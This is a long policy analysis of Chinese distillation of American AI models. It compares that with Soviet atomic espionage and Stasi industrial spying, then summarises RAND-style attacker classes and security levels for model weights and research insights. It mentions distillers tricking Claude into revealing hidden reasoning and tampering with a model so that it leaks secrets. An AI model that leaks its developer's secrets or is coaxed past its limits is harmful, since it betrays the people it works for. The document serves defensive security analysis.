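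Public documents confirm that Chinese researchers distil American models, though not that these particular campaigns took place. The documents include the papers that Reuters reviewed and Chinese research, found by the Jamestown Foundation, on distilling models without being detected. Much of the research that Jamestown found is by people affiliated with the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude when users ask, which Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes to training on Claude's answers. This behaviour is good evidence that the training data included Claude's text, but it doesn't show how much was included or who collected it.

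### The September advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named the same four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

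The agencies listed which models each company had queried and how it had disguised the traffic. On the Chinese state's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They presented no direct evidence that Beijing had directed or coordinated them, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

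Some of the dates don't fit the agencies' case. The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign had supplied training data for its V3 and R1 models, and they called V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But the teacher models they listed include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. Answers from those two can only have gone into later versions, so they can't have made the original V3 cheaper, though answers from the older GPT-4 models on the list could have.

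The claim about Moonshot is harder to assess. The agencies said that it had used Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same accusation on 22 July. Fable became publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model, and that it was likely largely from Fable. Moonshot might have used Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, but most of the training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights would take far longer than two weeks.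 The agencies may also know of earlier access that they haven't disclosed.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, after the accusation about K3, the ministry had made two claims that are hard to reconcile. It flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out.

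The ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to get the data.

### How much distillation adds

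US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement of distillation's effect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

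Small experiments give the cleanest evidence of what a student model gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained copies of an open model with about 3 billion weights on written-out solutions by GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and another copy on questions and final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model scored under 1 percent, the copy trained on final answers scored 3 percent, and the copies trained on solutions scored 52 to 55 percent. On the harder problems of the MATH test, the copies trained on solutions scored only 12 to 16 percent, against 11 percent for the copy trained on final answers.

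A teacher's written reasoning can therefore help a great deal with one kind of problem and very little with another. The student in this experiment also started from almost nothing, and part of its gain may have come from learning how to set out a solution. A company like Moonshot already has models that can do this, so it would probably gain less from similar data.

In a larger example, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 scored 97 percent on MATH and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A student with 32 billion weights came fairly close, with 94 and 62 percent. One with 1.5 billion scored 84 percent on MATH but only 34 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Judging by MATH alone would badly overestimate what the smallest student had learned.

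Epoch AI used results like these to ask whether distillation could make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation may let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Epoch calls the evidence patchy, and the estimate combines reductions in data with reductions in model size, which don't translate directly into reductions in computing power.

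Judging by their size, the campaigns probably helped some companies much more than others. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thinks that could meaningfully improve a model, since his own team's comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, although DeepSeek is the company American officials mention most.

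Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies. In his later post he argues that it helps most when a model enters a new field, and that it matters less overall as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data gives a model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Both writers train models on such data themselves, so they have direct experience of its limits but also a reason to play down the complaints.

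Kimi K3 has become the main test case. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index of capabilities exactly matched the existing Chinese trend. This counts against a sudden jump from copying Fable, but not against a steady contribution from distillation, which would already be part of the trend.

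On the public evidence, copying is better described as one factor than as the main reason. It may still be a big factor, because a several-fold saving in computing power is very valuable to a company that can't buy enough chips.

### Whether it is theft

People who call these campaigns theft point mostly to how the companies got the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. According to Anthropic, the distillers knowingly broke those terms, opened thousands of accounts under false pretences and tricked Claude into writing out the kind of reasoning that developers don't sell. At the talks in Chengdu, US officials warned that some of this could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in cases where it did, but made no concrete commitments.

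Defenders of distillation reply that it is a standard technique, that it isn't illegal in itself and that the distillers paid for the answers. Elon Musk has testified that his AI company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and that the practice is common in the industry. Academics and small developers in the United States have trained on such answers for years despite the same terms, and Lambert knows of no action against any of them. Writers, artists and publishers are also suing the accusers, saying AI companies trained on their work without permission. US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

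The two sides are partly talking about different acts. A customer who buys answers under its own name and trains a competing model on them has broken a contract. A company that uses thousands of false accounts to get around a ban has also deceived the seller, and US trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. The seller would still have to show that the buyer obtained a secret, which would be difficult for ordinary answers that any customer can buy and easier for hidden reasoning. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the distinction. In recent months, some have asked their industry regulator how ordinary use of foreign models differs from organised collection, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

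### What would have happened without the answers

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that someone sent the questions, and the request data is decent evidence of who they were. The totals could be too high or too low, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it noticed on its own model, and it had to separate their traffic from that of the resellers' other customers.

Anthropic can't tell from its logs what a company does with the answers after receiving them. The company might train its main model on them, use them in a small experiment or discard them because they made the student worse, which Lambert says happens quite often. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, but even then it couldn't see how good that model would have been without the answers.

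To measure how much a teacher's answers improve a model, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the answers and once without. *The Distillation Game* did this on a tiny scale. For frontier models, only the accused companies could run the comparison, and they have little reason to publish it. The run without the teacher's answers should include replacement data, because a developer without access to Claude could pay people to write examples or use an open model as the teacher. A writer at Interconnected expects that losing access for good would be a temporary setback for labs that rely on distillation, and that independent labs would be hit hardest.

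If American developers stopped distillers from training on their models' answers, the change in the gap between American and Chinese models over the following year would roughly indicate how much distillation had been narrowing it. But in November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, so if the gap widened, it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

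## What espionage achieved in the atomic bomb project and in East German industry

Only the accused companies know how good their models would have been without Claude's answers. Researchers can say more about two older cases of theft, because the states responsible have collapsed and parts of their intelligence files are now public. Soviet spies copied technical papers from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and historians have estimated how much time this saved the Soviet Union. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected industrial secrets in the West for two decades, and two economists have estimated how much this raised the productivity of East German industry.

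### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB agent Alexander Vassiliev. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb.

A fission bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough uranium or plutonium to keep a chain reaction going. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. The Nagasaki bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by explosives that squeezed it inwards. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a core squeezed to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much plutonium. This implosion design is much harder to work out than the Hiroshima design, but a spy can convey it in a few documents, and two spies each did. Getting it from two sources reassured the Soviet scientists that the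 FBI hadn't planted it. This mattered because the leaders of the Soviet programme feared execution if the first test failed.

The design also helped them get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, as the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply. Separating enough uranium-235 for a Hiroshima-type bomb from the poorer Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive. That ore was good enough for making plutonium, which works only with the implosion design.

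Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing the nuclear material, and spies supplied details of that work too. They handed over methods of separating uranium isotopes, designs of the Oak Ridge plant, data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

Some of the most useful information was public. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out certain technical details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, cared most about protecting those details. His critics thought that even the general outline would save the Soviet Union time, and the historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, thinks they were more right than wrong. The Soviet programme used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of new engineers, and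 filled some of its gaps using the spies' papers.

### Who the spies were, and why nobody stopped them

Historians have identified fewer than one in a thousand of the atomic bomb project's workers as Soviet spies. At an AI developer with 5,000 employees, the same share would mean fewer than five people. The true share may be higher, since one of the sources who supplied data on plutonium is still unidentified. The spies' seniority mattered more than their number, and a surprising proportion of the known spies held high positions.

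The two most important spies in the atomic bomb project were physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, and both were communists. Fuchs had fled Germany, where his work for the Communist Party made him a target of the Gestapo, and he offered to spy for the Soviet Union while doing nuclear research in England. He later took money from the KGB, but said he did so only to prove his loyalty. Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. He wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail the country at a peace conference. Few of the project's spies spied mainly for money, probably because they risked decades in prison or death.

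According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the atomic bomb project's security kept out the Axis powers and hid the project from the public and from politicians, who Groves feared would cut off the money if they learned how much he was spending. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies, but they were hostile to each other. The project could hardly reject everyone with communist sympathies, because many of the world's best scientists had them.

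American codebreakers eventually exposed both physicists by decrypting Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed after British investigators confronted him. Hall didn't confess, and the US government let him go because it was unwilling to reveal that it could read the cables. The public learned about him only in 1995, half a century after the theft. A few years without a confirmed theft of model weights are therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

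### Two or three years, or none

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. On those dates, spying cut the Soviet delay from six or seven years to four, removing at least a third of the American lead. Holloway adds that spying would have saved more time if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to the material during the war. Soviet scientists could make good use of the intelligence because by 1941 they had already gone a long way towards working out the conditions for a chain reaction.

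Gordin thinks it is an open question whether spying saved the Soviet scientists any time. They didn't dare trust the papers they received, so they checked the data repeatedly and adapted it to their own needs, which may have taken as long as doing the work themselves. He accepts that spying greatly reduced their uncertainty.

Holloway's view seems more likely to be right. His estimate of a two-to-three-year saving is an informed judgement, not a calculation, and could easily be off by a year. But checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and a team that copies a working bomb avoids the dead ends of a first attempt. The saving would be zero only if the checking had taken as long as all the research it replaced.

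Even if Gordin is right, the American design gave the Soviet programme useful certainty. Without the design, the programme might have been unlucky and taken much longer. A government that is sure of getting a weapon can also plan around it. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them. According to Holloway's dates, without spies the Soviet Union would not yet have had the bomb when the Korean War began.

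### The Stasi's records

Historians of the bomb have only one race to study. But the Stasi's files cover many industries over 20 years, so economists can compare the industries it learned a great deal about with those it learned little about.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate that East Germany's total factor productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's if the country had not spied on Western industry. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gain from spying was worth roughly 10 billion euros a year, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

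Glitz and Meyersson (2017) had estimated less than half that effect in a working paper with the same title, so the size evidently depends a good deal on the method of calculation. They also put West German industry at 2.9 times the productivity of East German industry in 1989. East German productivity was therefore about 35 percent of the western level, and the published estimate implies that it would have been about 30 percent without spying.

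East German productivity was growing by about 1.5 percent a year, so a gain of 15 percent was roughly equal to nine years of growth. At that pace, East Germany would have needed nearly 70 more years to reach West Germany's 1989 level. Two decades of very successful spying therefore made a useful but small difference to West Germany's lead.

The data come from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, and records the date, the source's code name and a few keywords for each piece. The median informant supplied four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Many informants were mid-level engineers or scientists at Western companies.

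East German companies could also ask the Stasi for specific technology. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents on a 1-megabit memory chip, then an advanced product, and samples of it. In 1988 several sources delivered parts of what he had requested.

### How the study tries to isolate the effect of spying

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industries. They then tested whether an industry's productivity gap with West Germany shrank in the three years after more information arrived. In simplified form, their equation is:

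Δ ln(*W*/*E*) = *ρ*(*S*/*Y*) + *ηP* − *θ* ln(*W*/*E*) + industry effect + year effect

*W* and *E* are an industry's productivity in West and East Germany. The left-hand side is the change in the productivity gap over the next three years. *S* is the number of stolen items that arrived over the previous three years, and *Y* is the East German industry's output in millions of euros. *P* is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, which stands in for their own research. The last two terms remove lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all industries in a given year.

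If spying helps, *ρ* should be negative. The working paper's main estimate is −0.049. A typical difference in *S*/*Y* (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros, and 1.4 × 0.049 is about 0.07. So when an industry received that much more stolen information, its gap after three years was roughly 7 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The Stasi did not place its spies at random. If it concentrated on industries that East Germany already expected to catch up, the main estimate would attribute to spying some progress that would have happened anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only the flow of information they could predict from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had recruited before it could know how industries would fare over the next two decades. They also examined what happened after productive informants stopped reporting,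 often probably because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods produced larger estimates of the effect than the main one, and the second estimate was more than twice as large, though the differences could be due to chance.

As a further check, they ran the comparison for 18 other Western countries, which received none of the information East Germany had stolen. Stasi reports on West German chemicals shouldn't have helped the chemical industry in France, and the economists found no sign of such an effect. West German growth didn't slow down either, so the gap must have narrowed because East German industry improved.

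From 1980 the Stasi graded many of its reports, and most of the benefit seems to have come from those it graded very valuable, which were fewer than 3 percent of the graded total. But reports it graded as low value also seem to have helped, and by more than those it graded as average, which is hard to square with the other results. This may be chance, or the Stasi's evaluators may have been poor judges. The study is more convincing about whether spying helped than about which reports helped.

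### What spying could not do for East Germany

East German industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. The working paper's figures imply that an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million, against an average of 0.31. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch reported an operational budget in the late 1980s of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year, which was tiny compared with the estimated gains from stealing. Managers may therefore have ordered technology from the Stasi and done less research of their own. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, because a company that copies a Western process may have nothing new to patent, however many researchers it employs.

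Spying also helped least where East Germany was furthest behind. Each item had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps, and Glitz and Meyersson could not find a reliable effect where the gaps were largest. They suspect that engineers close to the frontier could use new information, while others lacked the skills or equipment. Holloway gives much the same explanation for the success of Soviet physicists.

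About two thirds of the matched items the Stasi collected concerned electronics, far more than any other industry. West German productivity in electronics was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without spying, so espionage slowed East Germany's relative decline in the industry but did not reverse it.

The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that East German industrial espionage was ultimately a failure, but she welcomed the study, saying that it put numbers on her findings, according to Georgia Tech. Early on, spying helped East Germany copy the IBM 360, an important computer of the 1960s. The 1-megabit chip was a far bigger undertaking, and in her account the strategy stopped working there. Meyersson told the journal *Science*, in a passage reposted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up"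 but not a way to become a world leader. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) also notes that stolen technology often led the Soviet Union into technical dead ends.

Macrakis and the economists can both be right. A country that steals technology can be more productive than it would have been otherwise, yet still fall behind in the industry it cares about most and produce fewer inventions of its own.

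### When the thief competes with the victim

East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers, so the Stasi's thefts did little harm to West German industry. Modern thieves, however, often compete with their victims. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly disclosed incidents, most of them for China's benefit, and found that revenue and research spending at targeted American companies fell by about 40 percent within five years.

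Companies whose secrets never got out had no such fall. One was the paint maker Valspar, whose technical director downloaded trade secrets for a new employer but was arrested before he could hand them over. This comparison is good evidence that the thefts caused much of the damage. In the affected industries, American exports fell by 40 percent over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market rose as a result. They are less sure of these industry-level results, because Chinese exports also grew in industries where the spying had failed.

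A loss of 40 percent is surprisingly large and may partly reflect which thefts become public. The losses were also concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology might have stayed valuable for many years. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their techniques quickly, so a theft would probably do them less lasting harm. If some of the effect still applied to AI developers, a theft could shorten the lead both by helping the laggard and by leaving the leader with less money for research.

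### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both historical cases suggest that a thief gains most when it is already close behind. Leading Chinese developers are only months behind on average, which makes them more like the Soviet physicists of 1945 than East Germany's chip makers, so they should be able to use much of what they obtain. Like the East Germans, however, they face Western restrictions on buying advanced technology, which makes stealing it more attractive.

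AI may not have secrets as compact and decisive as the implosion design. If progress comes mainly from training larger models with more computing power, as the scaling hypothesis holds, a thief who steals a clever idea may not gain much. But even enlarging a known type of model requires getting thousands of engineering details right, and a large set of stolen documents can contain many of them. Ding copied more pages from Google than all the known atomic spies together passed on, though nobody has shown that a team could have rebuilt Google's system from them.

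Such a team would lack, among other things, tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and can't fully write down. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes how doctoral students acquire a "taste" for good research problems by watching how their advisers react to ideas, which is not something a spy can photograph. Transferring tacit knowledge usually means moving the person who has it. The Soviet Union made limited use of the atomic spies who moved there, because it didn't fully trust them. China did better with Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer who built Chinese missiles after the United States deported him over unproven allegations of spying. An AI developer can acquire tacit knowledge more easily, by hiring a rival's engineers.

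A shortage of physical inputs can hold back even a thief with perfect information, as the shortage of good uranium ore might have held back the Soviet bomb. The comparable input in AI is chips. But the plutonium design let the Soviet Union make do with poorer ore, and a stolen training method that needs less computing power could similarly help a developer with too few chips. Chip controls and protection of secrets therefore reinforce each other.

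Gordin's doubts apply less to AI, because a thief can check most stolen AI material quickly. Soviet scientists couldn't test a bomb design without building a bomb, but an AI developer can try a stolen training method on a small model, or give a stolen model test questions on the first day. Small trials can mislead, and a model may have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but neither problem would normally take years to deal with.

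The motives of future spies may differ as well. Most AI research takes place in private companies, where someone who takes secrets to a rival often risks dismissal or a lawsuit instead of execution. Money should therefore tempt more people than it did in the Manhattan Project. Nationalism or a belief that software should be free to everyone could still motivate some spies, as communism motivated Fuchs and Hall.

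The comparison fits model weights worst, because weights are a finished product and the atomic spies had nothing like that to steal. After receiving the plutonium design, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, produce the plutonium and assemble the bomb. East German engineers with a sample of a Western chip still had to learn how to manufacture it. A thief who stole a model's weights and already had the computers to run it could save nearly all the time needed to match that particular model, a much larger share than Holloway estimated for the bomb.

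That saving would not last long by itself. The Soviet Union could rely on a copied bomb for years, but a laggard that ran a stolen model instead of learning to train its own would have to steal again once the leader released a better one. East German industry similarly kept returning to the Stasi for stolen technology.

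## Expert assessments of who could steal what

A laggard that relies on stolen models has to keep stealing, so its progress depends partly on how well the leader defends itself. Court cases are a poor guide to how well defences work, because they mostly involve thieves who made mistakes. Two groups of researchers have instead asked specialists in security, intelligence and AI what different attackers could do. RAND published findings on model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights in 2026. Both reports set out what it would take to stop a given attacker, and leave developers to decide how much protection they need.

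### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

For its report on weights, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security in government, six were prominent security specialists from industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and news coverage.

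They sorted attacks by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind an operation. The budgets are upper limits.

| Class | Team | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
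| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's infrastructure | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

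The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold at the other two steps, so a developer that can hold off OC4 operations may still be far from holding off OC5. The $10 million limit for OC4 is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, and it excludes the tools and infrastructure that a state already has.

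The OC3 class includes both insiders and criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, would belong in this class.

The researchers then listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, grouped into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, breaking the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks that work only on AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means targeting people instead of machines. They included an attack if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public.

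Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each defence belonged in. For example, if OC3 was the weakest class that could plausibly manage an attack, RAND put the defences against that attack in security level 3 (SL3). Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

For weights, SL1 means standard commercial security products and good habits. At SL2, the developer also keeps every copy of the weights on servers, never on a laptop. SL3 adds defences against insiders. Fewer people have access, and they work through an interface that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the developer stops relying on software at the most critical points and builds limits into the hardware, including a cap on how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network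 except when the model is in production use. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware didn't exist. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but an SL5 system only as one that someone could plausibly claim would stop most OC5 operations.

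The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about what weaker attackers could do, but they agreed on little about higher security levels and the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it would ease that dispute.

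However these arguments are settled, eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and insiders could carry out its plan in full and still have no defence against those eight.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The participants rated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong for the attackers they were supposed to stop.

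Most participants specialised in security engineering, security leadership, hardware or human intelligence. Only one had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The panel therefore probably knew more about thieves than about how strict rules would affect a research team.

The researchers' final list has 44 kinds of attack in the same nine families. They count 38 as carried over from the work on weights, though the match isn't exact. Distillation, for instance, was on the 2024 list but isn't on the new one. Five of the six additions involve people, such as employees who leave, talk too freely, or work where someone can watch or overhear them. The sixth is tampering with an AI model so that it leaks secrets.

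Weights are easier to protect than insights because they are large and can stay in a few places. If a developer limited the data leaving its weight servers to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take over 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. A three-kilobyte page describing a training method would get through in three milliseconds, and a spy who can remember the page doesn't need the connection. The developer also can't keep its insights only on servers, because researchers need them for their daily work.

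The experts rated several weaknesses as feasible for every class to exploit, even OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible staff, former employees and compromised third-party software. These weaknesses come from the defender's mistakes, so the attacker's skill matters much less. The experts rated tampering with hardware before it reaches the developer as much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes manufacturing contacts or a lasting physical presence.

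The participants worried most about human intelligence gathering. AI researchers value open discussion and often don't know which technical details their employer considers secret, so they may give away an insight in conversation, which network filters can't prevent.

Few thieves could use a frontier training method themselves, so a rating of "feasible for every class" doesn't mean that every class is equally dangerous.

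### Dividing up what people know

Since a developer can't lock every insight away, it can try to make sure that no single person, laptop or account reveals very much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation, and the experts strongly agreed that it is the foundation of insight security. To show how it works, the researchers imagine a Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe responds to different data. With no divisions, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At SL1, the files are on secure systems, but any employee can still open them. The higher levels work differently:

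- **SL2:** Dr. Chen asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary of what she needs. The company relies on good judgement to enforce this.
- **SL3:** Each compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own secrecy agreement. Dr. Chen receives a summary with the techniques removed, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams.
- **SL4:** Two people must approve the request. Each compartment has separate encryption keys, and each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies who received it.
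- **SL5:** Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The teams sit in separate secure buildings, and staff carry the summary between them on a storage device under a two-person rule.

Suppose a company's secrets are divided into four compartments, and a spy agency has a 30% chance of recruiting someone in each. The chance of getting at least one recruit is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. If every employee could read everything, that one recruit could hand over all the company's secrets. With strict compartments, the agency still has a 76% chance of stealing some of them, but to steal them all it needs a recruit in every compartment, and the chance of that is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%.

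The calculation optimistically assumes that the four attempts are independent. An executive who oversees all four teams, or a supplier that serves them all, would give the agency a shortcut. An AI assistant that can read the whole codebase would too, because its suggestions might reveal one team's methods to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier developers increasingly worry about such assistants.

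### Weights at level 4, insights at level 2

A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention one that protects its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2 because it expects thieves to go for the weights. The definitions of the levels imply roughly the following:

| Attacker | Weights at SL4 | Insights at SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless someone is careless |
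| OC2 | Probably nothing | Probably little |
| OC3 | Probably nothing | An insider gets at least what the insider's own team knows; a criminal group gets whatever the accounts it takes over can open |
| OC4 | Nothing, in most operations | Probably most of what the attacker is looking for |
| OC5 | Quite possibly the weights | Probably most of what the attacker is looking for |

The weakest class of attacker with a good chance of stealing the weights is OC5, which has a budget of up to $1 billion. For stealing insights, it is OC3, which has a budget of up to $1 million. These limits aren't estimates of what a theft would cost, but the thousandfold difference is large enough that a sensible thief who could use the insights would try to steal them first.

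Whether this is a good plan depends on which thief the developer fears. A terrorist group, or a small state with few chips, couldn't train a frontier model even with perfect instructions, so it would want the weights, and protecting them at SL4 makes sense. But a rival developer has the chips and engineers to use stolen insights in every model it trains afterwards, so protecting those insights only at SL2 is a serious weakness in a race between developers.

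Protecting insights strongly but weights weakly wouldn't work either, because weights reveal some of the techniques that went into them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise developers to secure their weights to a suitable level first, then add measures to protect insights.

### What developers say they can withstand

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. The current documents from Anthropic and OpenAI differ considerably in how much they disclose about the attackers each company has in mind.

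Anthropic uses RAND's scale mostly in its recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do too.

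Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025, partly to make its weights harder to steal. For the less demanding of its two weapons thresholds, it expects to meet a standard that protects against individuals, fairly small teams and opportunistic theft of weights. Those attackers correspond roughly to OC2 and part of OC3, and are much less capable than an intelligence agency.

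GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of an earlier 2026 version of the policy, reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, and turned SL4 into a recommendation. Anthropic argued that a company that held back alone might fall behind. GovAI also notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection.

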